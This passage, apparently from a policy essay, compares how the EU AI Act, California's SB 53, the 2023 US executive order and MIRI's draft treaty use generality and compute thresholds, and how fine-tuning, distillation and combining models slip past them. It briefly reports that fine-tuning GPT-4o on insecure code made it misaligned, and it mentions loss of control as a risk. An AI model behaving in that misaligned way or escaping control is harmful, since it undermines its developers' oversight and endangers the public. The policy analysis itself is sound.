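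Amodei would rather have a law, and said in November that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing that could lead a regulator to block a model, and the longer waiting period. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules would mostly help large companies like Anthropic, since small ones couldn't afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, one of which, Accenture, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. The cost to small companies depends a good deal on which models a law covers, and a high threshold would exempt most of them.

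In September, governments showed little interest in slowing AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Hostility between governments can thus keep companies racing even when their chief executives say they would like to slow down together.

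### Laws that use generality as a trigger

A law on dangerous AI has to specify which systems it covers. If narrow systems were safe and general ones dangerous, the obvious test would be how general a system is. Lawmakers in Europe and California have made generality part of their tests.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document these models, among other duties. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

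Since "significant generality" is vague, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if it is trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech. Large models for playing chess or predicting the weather aren't general-purpose either.

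California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines the two tests differently. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained on a broad dataset using more than 10²⁶ operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. All developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold partly addresses the complaint about small companies.

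President Biden's executive order of October 2023 accounted better for dangerous narrow models. It required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict AI mainly by computing power rather than by breadth. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to register them. The international body in charge could make exceptions for fields it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so narrowness could still be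 a ground for exemption.

The table applies the four sets of rules to particular systems without accounting for where or when developers trained them. For AlphaFold 2, the training compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate, which is about 15 times Aguirre's.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US order of 2023 | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 3 × 10²¹ | Not general-purpose | Not covered | No report | Allowed |
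| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model | 6 × 10²³ | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered | Report required | Monitored |
| The Commission's speech-transcription model | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not covered | No report | At the limit |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Not covered | No report | Banned |

None of the four covers AlphaFold, as nearly everyone in this debate would want, but otherwise they differ. Only the US order treats the protein model as a greater concern than GPT-4, and Sandbrink's worry about experts with design tools gives some reason for that. But none of the thresholds would cover a small model like Urbina's, which needed far less than 10²³ FLOP.

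The company in the invented example would also have to consider fines. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, far less than an expected gain of $0.5 billion. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which equals the extra profit from building the general model. But a company that does the required paperwork and safety work pays no fine under either law and may still build the model.

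Companies can also comply with the law without changing much. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its actual decisions.

### How fine-tuning and combination blur the lines

These rules mostly classify a model by how its developer trained it. Other people can change what it does afterwards with very little computing.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GPT-4, that would be nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it misaligned and used a tiny fraction of that compute. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but someone who makes a dangerous change may not have to do a new assessment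 either.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which closes one gap, but distillation may open another. A developer could train a small specialist model from scratch to copy a frontier model's hacking skill. Training it would take far less compute, and it might not be general enough for the law to cover, even though it had the skill that worried people.

The US order's reporting thresholds worked poorly for models trained on mixed data. A developer could spend 9 × 10²⁵ operations training a model, 1% of them on DNA and protein sequences. That 1% is 9 × 10²³ operations, nine times the threshold for a biological model. But because the model's data are mainly text, the higher threshold would apply and the developer wouldn't have to report anything. A law that counted only the compute in a new training run would also miss a researcher who takes a released model such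 as Evo 2 and trains it on the viral sequences its developers left out, since that takes little compute.

Combining models is even harder to regulate because it may involve no training. In a case like the engineer's loop, a regulator could approve each part separately and never examine the combination. MIRI's draft treaty would cap further training of existing models and restrict some AI research, but a cap on training wouldn't stop anyone from connecting those models.

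The AI Act also largely exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and models made solely for scientific research. These exemptions protect ordinary science, but they could also cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei suggested a different approach in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Context's summary, *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outsiders would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A broad model that passed could go on sale. This approach fits the evidence on Astra and Mythos better than a test of breadth alone, since both models are general but behave differently. It would still miss dangerous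 models below the threshold, and someone would have to repeat the tests whenever a developer gave a model new tools.

### Making developers liable

Aguirre would leave more of the judgement to the courts. He proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so developers would have to pay for harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. Developers of narrow, passive or weaker systems would get a "safe harbour" from this rule. Companies would therefore have a reason to drop one of the three properties, and could choose which one.

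Amodei prefers to keep the existing fault-based rule. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect them from claims. Strict liability is the stronger deterrent, because a victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. Fault-based liability is more lenient toward a company that took reasonable care.

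Neither rule solves the problem in the invented example. The company can pay only $100 billion, so even under strict liability it expects to lose only $0.1 billion. A safe harbour would save the company at most that amount, and qualifying would mean giving up $0.6 billion in profit, so it would build the general model anyway. To change that decision, a government would have to charge the company for the risk in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance priced to reflect the full expected loss of $10 billion. But insurers couldn't pay $10 trillion either, and they have no past disasters on which to base a price.

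Liability should work better against smaller harms, which are also much more common. If the worst likely accident costs $5 billion, and the company can pay all of it, the company has a strong financial reason to prevent it. Courts would still have to decide whom to hold liable when someone combines several exempt systems into a dangerous one. In the engineer's case, that might be the engineer, her employer, or the developer of an oracle that answered every question correctly.

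For the largest risks, Aguirre wants legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, in addition to liability. Security features in the chips would help to enforce the caps. He would also require developers of the most dangerous systems to show, before building a system, that they can control it. A company that couldn't show this would have to build something less capable, less autonomous or narrower, no matter how much more the general system would have earned.
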